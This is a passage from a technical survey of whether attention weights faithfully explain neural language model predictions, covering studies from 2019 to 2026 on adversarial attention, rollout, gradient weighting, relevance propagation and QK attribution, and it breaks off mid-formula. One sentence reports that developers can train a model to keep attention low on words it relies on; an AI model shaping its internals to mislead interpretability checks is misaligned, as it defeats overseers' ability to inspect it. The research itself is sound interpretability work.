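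"Attention is not not Explanation" gets its best evidence for attention from an experiment with a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. The experiment imposed attention weights from different sources on the network, then trained it and measured its F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
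| The simple network's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| An adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights helped much less, except on Anemia, where the adversarial model had stayed closer to the original. This is strong evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary and tend to be higher on words that matter for the task.

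The F1 scores don't show whether the weights fall on the words that mattered to the BiLSTM. The adversarial IMDB model in the table scored 0.905 on its own, slightly above the original, yet its weights helped the word-by-word network less than uniform weights did. Its recurrent layers had probably moved useful information to unusual positions, where its own attention could use it but a word-by-word network could not. Weights can therefore be bad guides to the useful words and still play their normal part in the model that computed them. This part of the defence of attention also depends on labelled data, because calculating F1 scores requires the correct answers.

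Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others doesn't count against it. If it has to be the one faithful account of how the model links inputs to outputs, they agree that the adversarial models should concern researchers. In their survey, Bibal and colleagues trace this difference to assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Jain and Wallace reason from similar decisions on a single text, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter reason about whole models and what they have learned.

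### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether a higher attention weight marks a more important vector among those that enter the attention layer, whatever information each vector contains. This is a weaker claim than saying that the weights identify important words in the input, which they did not test.

Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten possible classes. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others attended to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these they tested the sentence weights. They set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer to see whether the model chose a different class, which can be checked without labels. The rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking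 to a size that did not occur in training.

Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When removing the random one had the larger effect, the two weights were usually close. But in the recurrent models that attended to sentences, typically ten or fewer, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed only about 9% to 14% of decisions, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith think redundancy partly explains this, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify its topic.

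To allow for redundancy, they removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention weight with a random order and with a ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the winning class's probability is to each attention weight.

Attention often did better than the random order, but the gradients usually did better still. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was at least 1.6 times as likely as the attention ranking to change the decision first. In many of the word-level models, the decision changed only after the removal of a large fraction of the words, most of which had tiny weights. A heatmap that highlights three or four words would understate how much text supported such a decision.

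The gradient ranking has an advantage because it estimates the effect of lowering a weight, which is close to what the test measures. But it came from the same model and needed no labels, so anyone reading the attention weights could have used this better information instead. When Serrano and Smith removed the mixing by giving the attention layer separate word vectors, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same contrast with their averaging encoder.

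All these experiments concern models trained only to do a task. Bibal and colleagues report that developers can also train a model to keep its attention weights low on words it still relies on.

### What carries over to transformers

Attention in a BiLSTM is one layer near the end of the network, whereas a transformer has many attention heads in every layer, and these heads also mix information between tokens. Serrano and Smith note that multi-head attention may behave differently from the kind they tested, and Jain and Wallace restrict their main conclusion to recurrent networks.

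Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the uniform-attention test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. These are the accuracies for four of their five tasks.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned | BiLSTM, uniform | DistilBERT, learned | DistilBERT, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.879 |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.832 |
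| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.667 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.599 |

The BiLSTM's accuracy barely depended on its attention in any of these tasks. DistilBERT's accuracy depended heavily on attention when comparing two sentences, but hardly at all when classifying film reviews. We therefore can't assume that a transformer's attention is unimportant, at least on sentence pairs. However, a drop in accuracy shows only that the model depends on its learned attention weights in general, not which weight was the reason for a particular answer.

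Neely and colleagues also extended the comparison of rankings to five newer attribution methods. They compared the methods' rankings with one from DistilBERT's attention weights, combined across layers using a method called attention rollout. One of the five, LIME, removes random words from a text and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The other four, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP, measure how far each token moves the output away from a neutral baseline.

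In the transformer, attention agreed poorly with the other methods, with an average τ of 0.156. The other methods agreed even less with one another, averaging 0.093 when pairs in which one method is an approximation built on the other are excluded. The corresponding averages in the BiLSTM were 0.185 and 0.350, so attention looked like an outlier only in that model.

This matters for the premise about rankings, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had not challenged. Neely and colleagues object that it assumes a single ideal ranking that every method should find. If such a ranking exists, at most one of these widely divergent methods can be close to it, and the correlations don't show which. If several rankings are equally valid, because each captures a different part of the model's behaviour, faithful methods may disagree. Either way, disagreement between two methods doesn't show whether either one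 is faithful.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) added that methods can rank words differently even when their heatmaps look alike. In one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average Kendall's τ between them was 0.01. This can happen because τ counts every pair of words equally. Suppose two methods put the same word first among 100 and order the other 99 at random. They agree on the 99 pairs that include the top word, while agreements and disagreements on the other 4,851 pairs cancel out on average. With 4,950 pairs in total, the expected τ is 99/4,950, or 0.02.

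Jain and Wallace anticipated the problem that unimportant words add noise to the correlations. They answered that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out in their BiLSTMs, but those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. This answer is reasonable for BiLSTMs but doesn't work for DistilBERT, where hardly any unrelated methods agree. Attention's low correlations with other measures in a transformer are therefore weak evidence against using it as an explanation.

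Instead of correlation, the 2022 paper recommends trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations fit their intuitions about the task, a check that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In 2022, Bibal and colleagues reviewed several dozen contributions to the dispute and found that whether attention weights explain predictions depends partly on the task. In one study they cite, changing the learned attention weights of recurrent networks had little effect on tasks with a single text but seriously harmed performance in translation and in tasks with two texts. The DistilBERT accuracies show a similar divide, despite the study's prediction that networks built on self-attention would depend on their weights for single texts too.

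Bibal and colleagues also explain why the dispute was hard to settle. Researchers used different tasks, networks and definitions of explanation, often without citing each other, and few had studied models with many attention heads. Those few mostly described what the heads do across many texts, not why a model made a particular decision.

### A transformer small enough to check

Some of these difficulties disappear in a model whose output one can write as a formula, because there the formula can replace agreement between methods as the standard. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with one layer of several attention heads, no MLP and no residual stream. It computes its output from the classification token's row of weights. For a single head, the output is

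f = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where αₜ is the weight on token t and sₜ is the score that the final layer gives to that token's value vector. A positive total means a positive review. An attention heatmap shows only the α's. It leaves out the scores, which determine whether a token counts for or against the label and by how much.

Suppose that in a long review "popular" has a weight of 0.06 and a score of 1, while "questionable" has a weight of 0.04 and a score of −10. Multiplying weight by score, they contribute 0.06 and −0.4 to the output. A heatmap of the weights ranks "popular" higher, although "questionable" changes the output far more and in the opposite direction. Lopardo and colleagues show a real case with these two words, in which both the average and the maximum of the weights across heads put "popular" first, but none of the other methods they tried did.

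Lopardo and colleagues then derived what those other methods compute for this model. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding has two parts, both proportional to αₜ. One comes from the change in the value that the head copies. The other comes from the change in the token's key, which alters the weight itself. This second part is larger when the token's score is far from the weighted average. Since both parts contain αₜ, weights and gradients should correlate to some extent in a network this simple. They caution that this may not hold for deeper models.

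For LIME, they proved that in long texts the number assigned to a token is approximately

1.5 × (αₜsₜ − αₜ′sₜ′)

where αₜ′ and sₜ′ are the weight and score of the blank token that LIME puts in place of a removed word. If the blank contributes nothing, "popular" gets 0.09 and "questionable" gets −0.6. These have the right signs and the right proportions. If the blank happens to contribute as much as the word it replaces, LIME gives the word a value near zero, so the choice of blank matters.

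Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more insight than attention weights alone. This is convincing for their model, because anyone can compare each method with the sum that produces the output. Extending the conclusion to large transformers requires more caution. They acknowledge that approximation errors may grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network the value vectors no longer correspond to single words. But adding layers does not restore the information about scores that a heatmap of weights omits.

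They also cite work relevant to the old argument from alternative weights. In one study, small transformers trained in the ordinary way to recognise correctly nested brackets learned very different solutions, including some in which a layer's attention pattern was close to random. Wiegreffe and Pinter had asked for alternatives that a trained model would really produce, and these arose without a search or adversarial training. However, the task is artificial, and in such a small network other parts can easily compensate for an uninformative layer.

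### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on transformers gives little support to the view that raw attention weights explain an output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) treated this view as an assumption of early researchers. Barbero and colleagues (2025) measured attention sinks, which are a reason for caution that the BiLSTM experiments could not have revealed.

Two papers are too few to establish a consensus, and neither directly continued the 2019 dispute. In 2024, Naim and Asher still argued that a corrected form of attention can explain predictions. Their correction, like Lopardo and colleagues' formula, uses the value vectors, which the 2019 heatmaps left out.

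## Measuring what the attended tokens contribute

An attention weight affects a prediction only through the vector it multiplies. Lopardo and colleagues could show this exactly for a one-layer classifier because its output is a sum of weights times scores. In a full-size transformer, a head's output passes through many later heads and MLPs before it reaches the logits, so researchers have had to approximate its effect on them.

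No approximation is necessary for a head in the last layer if we ignore the last MLP and the final rescaling. Take the head at "in" that gives weights of 0.665 to "Rome", 0.245 to "is" and 0.090 to "in". Let f(xₜ) be the value vector of token t after multiplication by the output matrix, and let u be the unembedding vector for "Italy". Then

contribution of token t = αₜ × (f(xₜ) · u)

The dot product f(xₜ) · u is the amount that token t would add to the logit if it had a weight of 1. Suppose these amounts are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0 for "Italy", and −0.2, 2.0 and −1.0 for "France".

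| Token | Weight | Contribution to "Italy" | Contribution to "France" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.665 | 0.067 | −0.133 | 0.200 |
| "is" | 0.245 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0 |
| "in" | 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.090 | 0 |

"Rome" has the most attention weight, but it adds only about a seventh as much to the logit of "Italy" as "is" does. "In" lowers the logit. The ranking changes again in the last column, where "Rome" accounts for everything this head does to put "Italy" ahead of "France", because "is" and "in" affect both countries' logits equally.

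### Vector norms

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* proposes the simplest correction, which is to measure the length of the weighted vector, ‖αₜ f(xₜ)‖. This measure ignores the vector's direction. For a layer with several heads, the paper adds the heads' weighted vectors for a token before taking the length, so opposite vectors cancel. The calculation doesn't involve any particular output, so it can be used in every layer.

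They applied it to BERT base on 992 Wikipedia extracts with an average of 122 tokens. In a typical head, the length of the transformed vector f(x) varied by about 22% around its mean. For the separator token, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave the token a high weight tended to multiply a short vector. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Including vector length therefore corrects a heatmap mainly at attention sinks such as the separator token. Vectors also tend to be longer for rare words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its average vector length was 0.75, while rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight.

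In a second experiment, the researchers checked weights and lengths against human word alignments in translation. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight, or with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for lengths, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program. The best layer here was also the one with the greatest average weighted length, so it could have been found without the human alignments.

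However, these figures are for the English word the decoder had just read. Explaining a prediction requires results for the word the decoder was about to produce, and there the best layer had an error rate of 41.4% with lengths and 47.7% with weights. The label-free rule also failed for this word, selecting a layer with an error rate of 83.0%. A long vector shows that a head moved a lot of information, but that information may have been about the previous word.

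Ignoring direction causes a similar problem in our example. Suppose u has length 1 and the vectors f(xₜ) for "Rome", "is" and "in" have lengths of 0.2, 2 and 4. Their weighted lengths are 0.133, 0.489 and 0.360. "In" ranks second, although it lowers the logit for "Italy" and most of its vector points in directions that don't affect that logit.

### Attention rollout

Vector norms describe one layer at a time, so they don't show which words the vectors at each position came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input tokens. They average the heads' weights in each layer to get one table W, and then compute

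A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A(last layer) × … × A(second layer) × A(first layer)

The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Multiplying the matrices sums the weights of all paths by which information could travel from an input token to a later position.

For example, a two-layer decoder reads the tokens "Rome" and "in". "Rome" can attend only to itself. The token "in" gives "Rome" an attention weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second, and gives the rest to itself.

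1. Averaging with the identity matrix turns the row for "in" into 0.3 and 0.7 in the first layer, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. The row for "Rome" is still 1 and 0.
2. Information from "Rome" can stay in place during the first layer and move to "in" during the second. This path has a weight of 1 × 0.1 = 0.10.
3. It can also move during the first layer and stay at "in" during the second, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
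4. Rollout therefore gives "Rome" 0.37 and leaves 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for "in".

The last layer's weights alone would give "Rome" only 0.2, because they miss what "in" had already received.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token with a blank, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with rankings from attention. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

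| Weights from the classification token | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout did much better than raw attention in the last layer, which is the layer people usually look at. But raw weights from the first layer, where each vector still represents one word, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. All the methods did badly on DistilBERT trained to classify sentences from film reviews. In its last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

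Attention flow, in the last row of the table, is Abnar and Zuidema's other method. It treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input token to the chosen position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout, and *AtMan* (2023) rejected flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

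Rollout has a more basic problem in decoders. The first token can attend only to itself, so whatever rollout traces back to it stays there. If "in" divided its attention equally between "Rome" and itself in each of 32 layers, rollout would multiply the share assigned to "in" by 0.75 per layer. "In" would end up with 0.75³², or about 0.0001, and "Rome" with the remaining 0.9999. Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders, and warned that in decoders both of their methods would favour early tokens unless one first corrected for how many positions each token can attend to.

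*AtMan* tested rollout on a generative decoder and found large artifacts at the last two image patches rather than the first. The suspected cause was the decoder's mask. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention inside the model and measures the effect. The paper had to use its own adaptation of rollout, so another version might do better.

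Rollout has two other faults that better normalisation would not correct. It assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer, even where the heads put nearly all their weight on a sink and add almost nothing. It also ignores the value vectors, so it gives the same numbers whether we ask about "Italy" or "France". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only to describe how attention spreads information, not how the model's internal vectors change. This use is reasonable, but it doesn't explain a prediction.

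### Weighting attention by gradients

To make the explanation depend on the output, one can multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which is how fast the logit would change if that weight changed. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine the two for each layer as

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

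Here A is a head's table of weights, ∇A contains the gradients of the chosen output with respect to those weights, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. A running table R begins as the identity matrix, and each layer changes it to R + ĀR. As in rollout, this traces the contributions back to the input tokens.

In our example, the gradients of the "Italy" logit with respect to the three weights are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.067, 0.489 and −0.090, the same contributions as in the first table. The gradient thus includes the effect of the value vector, so we don't need to extract that vector. For a head in an earlier layer, the gradient also includes what later heads and MLPs do with the head's output. The explanation for "France" would be different because its gradients would be different.

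Setting negative products to zero removes "in" from the explanation of "Italy", although it did affect the logit. The errors are worse when heads disagree. Suppose "is" contributes 0.4 through one head and −0.5 through another. Its total contribution is −0.1, so it counts against the output. But the formula replaces −0.5 with zero before averaging the two heads, so "is" gets a score of 0.2 in favour. Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for adding up contributions that should have cancelled out, but such contributions don't cancel in their own formula either.

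Gradients also describe only small changes. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, derive the product of weight and gradient as a first-order approximation, which assumes that the output is linear in the weights. That is true of our last-layer head but not of a head whose output passes through an MLP. Suppose a later MLP adds 1 to the logit of "Italy" whenever its input is above 1, no matter how far above. In "Rome, the Eternal City, is in", "Rome" and "the Eternal City" might each add 2 to that input. A small change to either weight then leaves the logit unchanged, so both gradients are zero and both names score zero, even though together they cause the whole increase.

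Eggen and colleagues divide the gradient-weighted attention among the tokens using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a group's payoff, over all the groups of other tokens it could join. In the simplest version they propose, a group's payoff is the total gradient-weighted attention its members receive from the classification token. Each token then adds the same amount to any group, so its Shapley value equals its original gradient-weighted attention. Another version counts the attention between pairs of tokens, and in that version the Shapley calculation does change the values. Both versions keep the straight-line assumption, because they compute payoffs from the gradients rather than by running the model on different groups of tokens.

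Researchers have kept using the combination despite these weaknesses. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) lists four later methods that also add gradients to their explanations of transformers: DIX, BI, Grad-ECLIP and TAM.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the score of one output and divides it among the components that produced it, then divides each component's share among its own inputs, and so on back to the tokens. If unit i adds up inputs xⱼ multiplied by learned numbers wⱼᵢ, its relevance Rᵢ is shared out as

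Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) × Rᵢ

A unit that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes 75% of its relevance back to the first and 25% to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the tokens' scores should add up to the output's score.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) identifies two places in a transformer where this fails. The first is the attention head, which multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input. In our example, "is" contributes 0.245 × 2.0 = 0.489. The basic rule assigns the full 0.489 to the weight and again to the value, so the total doubles. The second is the residual connection, which adds vectors that can nearly cancel. If 1,001 and −1,000 add up to 1, a relevance of 1 becomes relevances of 1,001 and −1,000. Chefer and colleagues rescale the results at both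 places to keep the total constant and the individual values moderate.

They then multiply each attention weight's relevance by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads, and combine the layers much as rollout does. They tested the method on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, by masking more and more of each image in the order the explanation gave. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are masked first, and slowly when the least relevant are. The table shows average percentage accuracy as they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels.

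| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Attention rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Relevance and gradients, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 |
| Relevance and gradients, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from adding relevance and gradients to the last layer. Tracking information through the other layers adds comparatively little, at least in this model, and rollout performs nearly as well as the full method when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The explanations require no labels, but the test needs them because it measures accuracy.

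#### Letting relevance pass through the softmax

Relevance methods also differ in how they treat the attention weights. A token affects a head's output both by supplying a value and by taking weight away from other tokens. If we mask "Rome" in our example, the softmax raises the weights of "is" and "in" to 0.731 and 0.269, and the head adds 1.193 to the logit of "Italy" instead of 0.466. Through its value, "Rome" contributes 0.067 to the logit, but its presence lowers the logit by 0.727 overall because it draws weight away from "is".

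Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The contribution of 0.067 is what the head copied from "Rome" in this run. The drop of 0.727 is how much smaller the head's effect would have been without "Rome", after the softmax redistributed that token's weight to the others. An explanation that holds the attention weights fixed can't show how tokens compete for weight.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe two methods that treat the weights differently. AttnLRP, from 2024, has rules for passing relevance back through the softmax and through the product of weights and values. Its variant CP-LRP blocks the path through the weights and follows only the values. In our example, CP-LRP would suit someone who wants to know what the head copied. Passing relevance through the softmax accounts for the competition between tokens, but only for small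 changes. Slightly raising the score of "Rome" would lower the "Italy" logit at a rate of about 0.24 per point of score, but we can't infer from this rate that removing "Rome" altogether would raise the logit by 0.727.

Chen and colleagues also object that different propagation rules give different scores, and that the theory doesn't establish which rule is right or what a score means. The objection is fair, because requiring the total to stay constant, though sensible, still allows many ways of dividing it.

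### Information Flow Routes

Information Flow Routes, another method from 2024, works backward from the output without using the output's logit. It uses a proximity rule to measure how much each component contributed to a vector in the residual stream, and it passes back a share of the vector's L1 mass, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Its token scores are therefore never negative and are the same for every possible next token. It would treat "in" as a contributor to "Italy", as vector norms do, and it would give the same scores for "Italy" and "France", as rollout does.

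Chen and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 small. In one test, they gave the model 100 prompts with three different names each and measured the third name's share of the credit for predicting that name and for predicting the second name. A method that depends on the output should give the third name much more credit in the first case. In another test, on 300 ordinary sentences, they deleted tokens once from most to least important and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two probability curves for the predicted token.

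| Method | Credit for predicting itself | Credit for predicting the second name | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 54.5% | −4.3% | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9% | 2.5% | 0.049 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.084 |
| Random order | – | – | −0.001 |

Information Flow Routes gave the third name the same credit in both cases, as its design implies, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP clearly separated the two outputs. Yet Information Flow Routes had the highest deletion score of the three, just below the 0.085 of UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' own method. A method can evidently score high on deletion by identifying tokens that matter for the sentence in general, even if it can't show why the model produced one name and not another. AttnLRP would be the better choice for explaining why the model wrote "Italy" and not "France", despite its lower score.

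### Learning how to combine the heads

All these methods fix in advance how to combine the heads, but a second model can instead learn to do it from examples. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark as the justification for a label. For each token, ExpNet receives two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer: the weight that the classification token gives to that token, and the weight that the token gives to the classification token. With these 24 inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units, ExpNet has only 417 adjustable parameters. BERT's own parameters stay fixed.

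The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2), detecting hate speech (HateXplain), and judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. The scores are F1, calculated over tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
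| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on every task, including tasks for which it had no annotations in training, but the comparison favours it. Mihaila made the other explanation methods mark a fixed number of tokens per text (3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain), while ExpNet could mark any number. This may explain why random marking beat all twelve established methods on CoLA. When Mihaila compared how well the methods ranked the tokens, without a cut-off, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

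Some of the "human" annotations also came from a language model. Of the three training sets, only HateXplain came with markings made by people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words in the other two, after Mihaila had refined the instructions on 30 hand-marked examples per task. According to the paper's main text, two people independently annotated the test sets for these two tasks, but according to its appendix, two people checked a subset of the language model's markings.

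A more important question is whether ExpNet's scores reflect the causes of BERT's predictions. BERT's classifier uses only the final vector of the classification token. In the last layer, the attention weight from "waste" to the classification token can change only the final vector of "waste", which the classifier never uses. Twelve of ExpNet's 24 inputs are weights of this kind, so they can't have affected the prediction. Yet when Mihaila trained the network on only those 12, it scored 0.503 on HateXplain, compared with 0.484 for the 12 weights that can affect the prediction and 0.473 for the full version.

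These inert weights presumably help because earlier layers have already encoded which words are offensive, and traces of that information appear in many weights, whether or not the classifier uses them. ExpNet can use these traces to match people's choices without identifying what produced the label. Because of its training target, its output estimates which words a person would cite to justify a label. This is a plausible explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and Mihaila accepts the description "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". It is least useful when the model is wrong, because ExpNet was trained only on correct predictions and so has no examples of a label that rests on the wrong words.

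If the second network were trained on ablation effects, its scores would instead estimate how much removing each token would change the probability of the model's output. One would remove tokens from many texts, record the changes in probability, and train the network to predict them from attention weights. This needs no annotations or correct answers, and wrong outputs are as useful for training as right ones. Anyone could check an estimate on a new text by removing the token.

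Such estimates would share the weaknesses of leave-one-out, including its failure when either of two clues is enough. The network could also learn from attention weights that don't affect the output, since a weight can predict the effect of a removal without being part of the cause. Accurate estimates would save computation by replacing many extra runs, but they would only show that attention contains enough information to predict the effects, not that the model used those weights to produce its output.

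### Comparisons on larger language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared eight attribution methods and a random baseline on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. These models are much larger than BERT and GPT-2 small, though still small for 2026. The tasks were two kinds of sentiment classification, yes-or-no questions, and two kinds of open-ended writing.

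One of the methods was their own, Grad-ELLM. It multiplies the three quantities from our example: a token's weight, its value vector, and the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the head's output. It then sets negative totals to zero. Grad-ELLM replaces the real attention weights, which Huang and Chan consider too concentrated on a few tokens, with query-key products rescaled so that the best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0. For our scores of 2, 1 and 0, this gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and contributions of 0.1, 1.0 and 0 for "Rome", "is" and "in". The order is right, but the contributions no longer measure what the head copied, and the token with the lowest score gets zero whatever its value vector contains.

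Huang and Chan scored the methods in two ways. For sufficiency, they randomly blanked tokens but usually kept those with high scores, and measured how little the output changed. For comprehensiveness, they usually blanked the high-scoring tokens and measured how much the output changed. Higher numbers are better for both.

On average sufficiency, the best methods scored 0.505 on one model and 0.467 on the other. Raw attention from the last layer scored 0.493 and 0.461, slightly better than Grad-ELLM's 0.487 and 0.454. Random scores got 0.427 and 0.365. By this measure, the corrections to attention made almost no improvement on the raw weights, and no method was clearly best.

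Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, scoring 0.919 on the first and 0.520 on the second, compared with 0.768 and 0.507 for raw attention. But its large lead on the first model comes from the yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398 and raw attention scored 1.574. Across the other four tasks, raw attention averaged about 0.57 and Grad-ELLM about 0.55. Across all five tasks on that model, raw attention did slightly worse than random scores, which averaged 0.779.

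Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text or, for comprehensiveness, blanked more than about half. They leave open whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order or these tasks require a lot of context. If the model needs most of the text to produce its output, even a perfect ranking would do little better than chance when only a few words remain.

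## Explaining why a head attended where it did

Token attribution methods can show that a word contributed to a prediction through a particular head, but not why the head attended to that word. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier analysis at Anthropic had found that the word "Sally" in the first sentence strongly and directly influenced the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, object that this amounts to saying the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than to any of the other eleven in the text.

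The earlier analysis treated the attention weights as constants. This makes it easy to calculate how one part of the model influences another, but it can't explain where the weights came from. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this the biggest remaining question in their work. They point out that a model answering a multiple-choice question has to attend to one of the options, and that all the interesting logic is in how it selects that option.

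### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain a head's attention score with QK attribution. The method needs a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that stands for a recognisable property, such as being the name of an aunt or uncle, and its activation measures how strongly the feature is present.

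The score then splits into parts as follows:

1. The autoencoder writes the vector at the query position as a sum of features, each multiplied by its activation. It adds a constant vector, the bias, and whatever it failed to reproduce, the error. It does the same at the key position.
2. The head multiplies the vector at the query position by its query matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up, so the query is a sum of smaller queries, one for each feature. The key is likewise a sum of smaller keys.
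3. The score is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by √dₖ. The dot product of two sums is the sum of the dot products of all pairs.

This gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ + terms with biases and errors

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, and qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that those features would produce on their own. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same double sum and points out that qᵢ · kⱼ depends only on the model's learned matrices. It is therefore the same for every text, and only the activations change.

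In "Rome is in", our head gave "Rome" a score of 2. Suppose two features are active at each position.

| Feature at "in" | With "city" at "Rome" (activation 3) | With "first word" at "Rome" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "place name expected" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "preposition" (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

The four products add up to 1.8, and the bias and error terms make up the remaining 0.2. On this account, the head matched "Rome" mainly because a place name was due and "Rome" is a city. If each position had 100 active features, there would be 10,000 products, so researchers sort them by size and read only the largest.

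### Finding the heads that carried an influence

QK attribution works for any head, but most heads have little to do with a given prediction. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which measure how much of one feature's influence on another passed through each head. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of a head is

loading = aₛ × aₜ × (vₜ · OVvₛ) × attention weight

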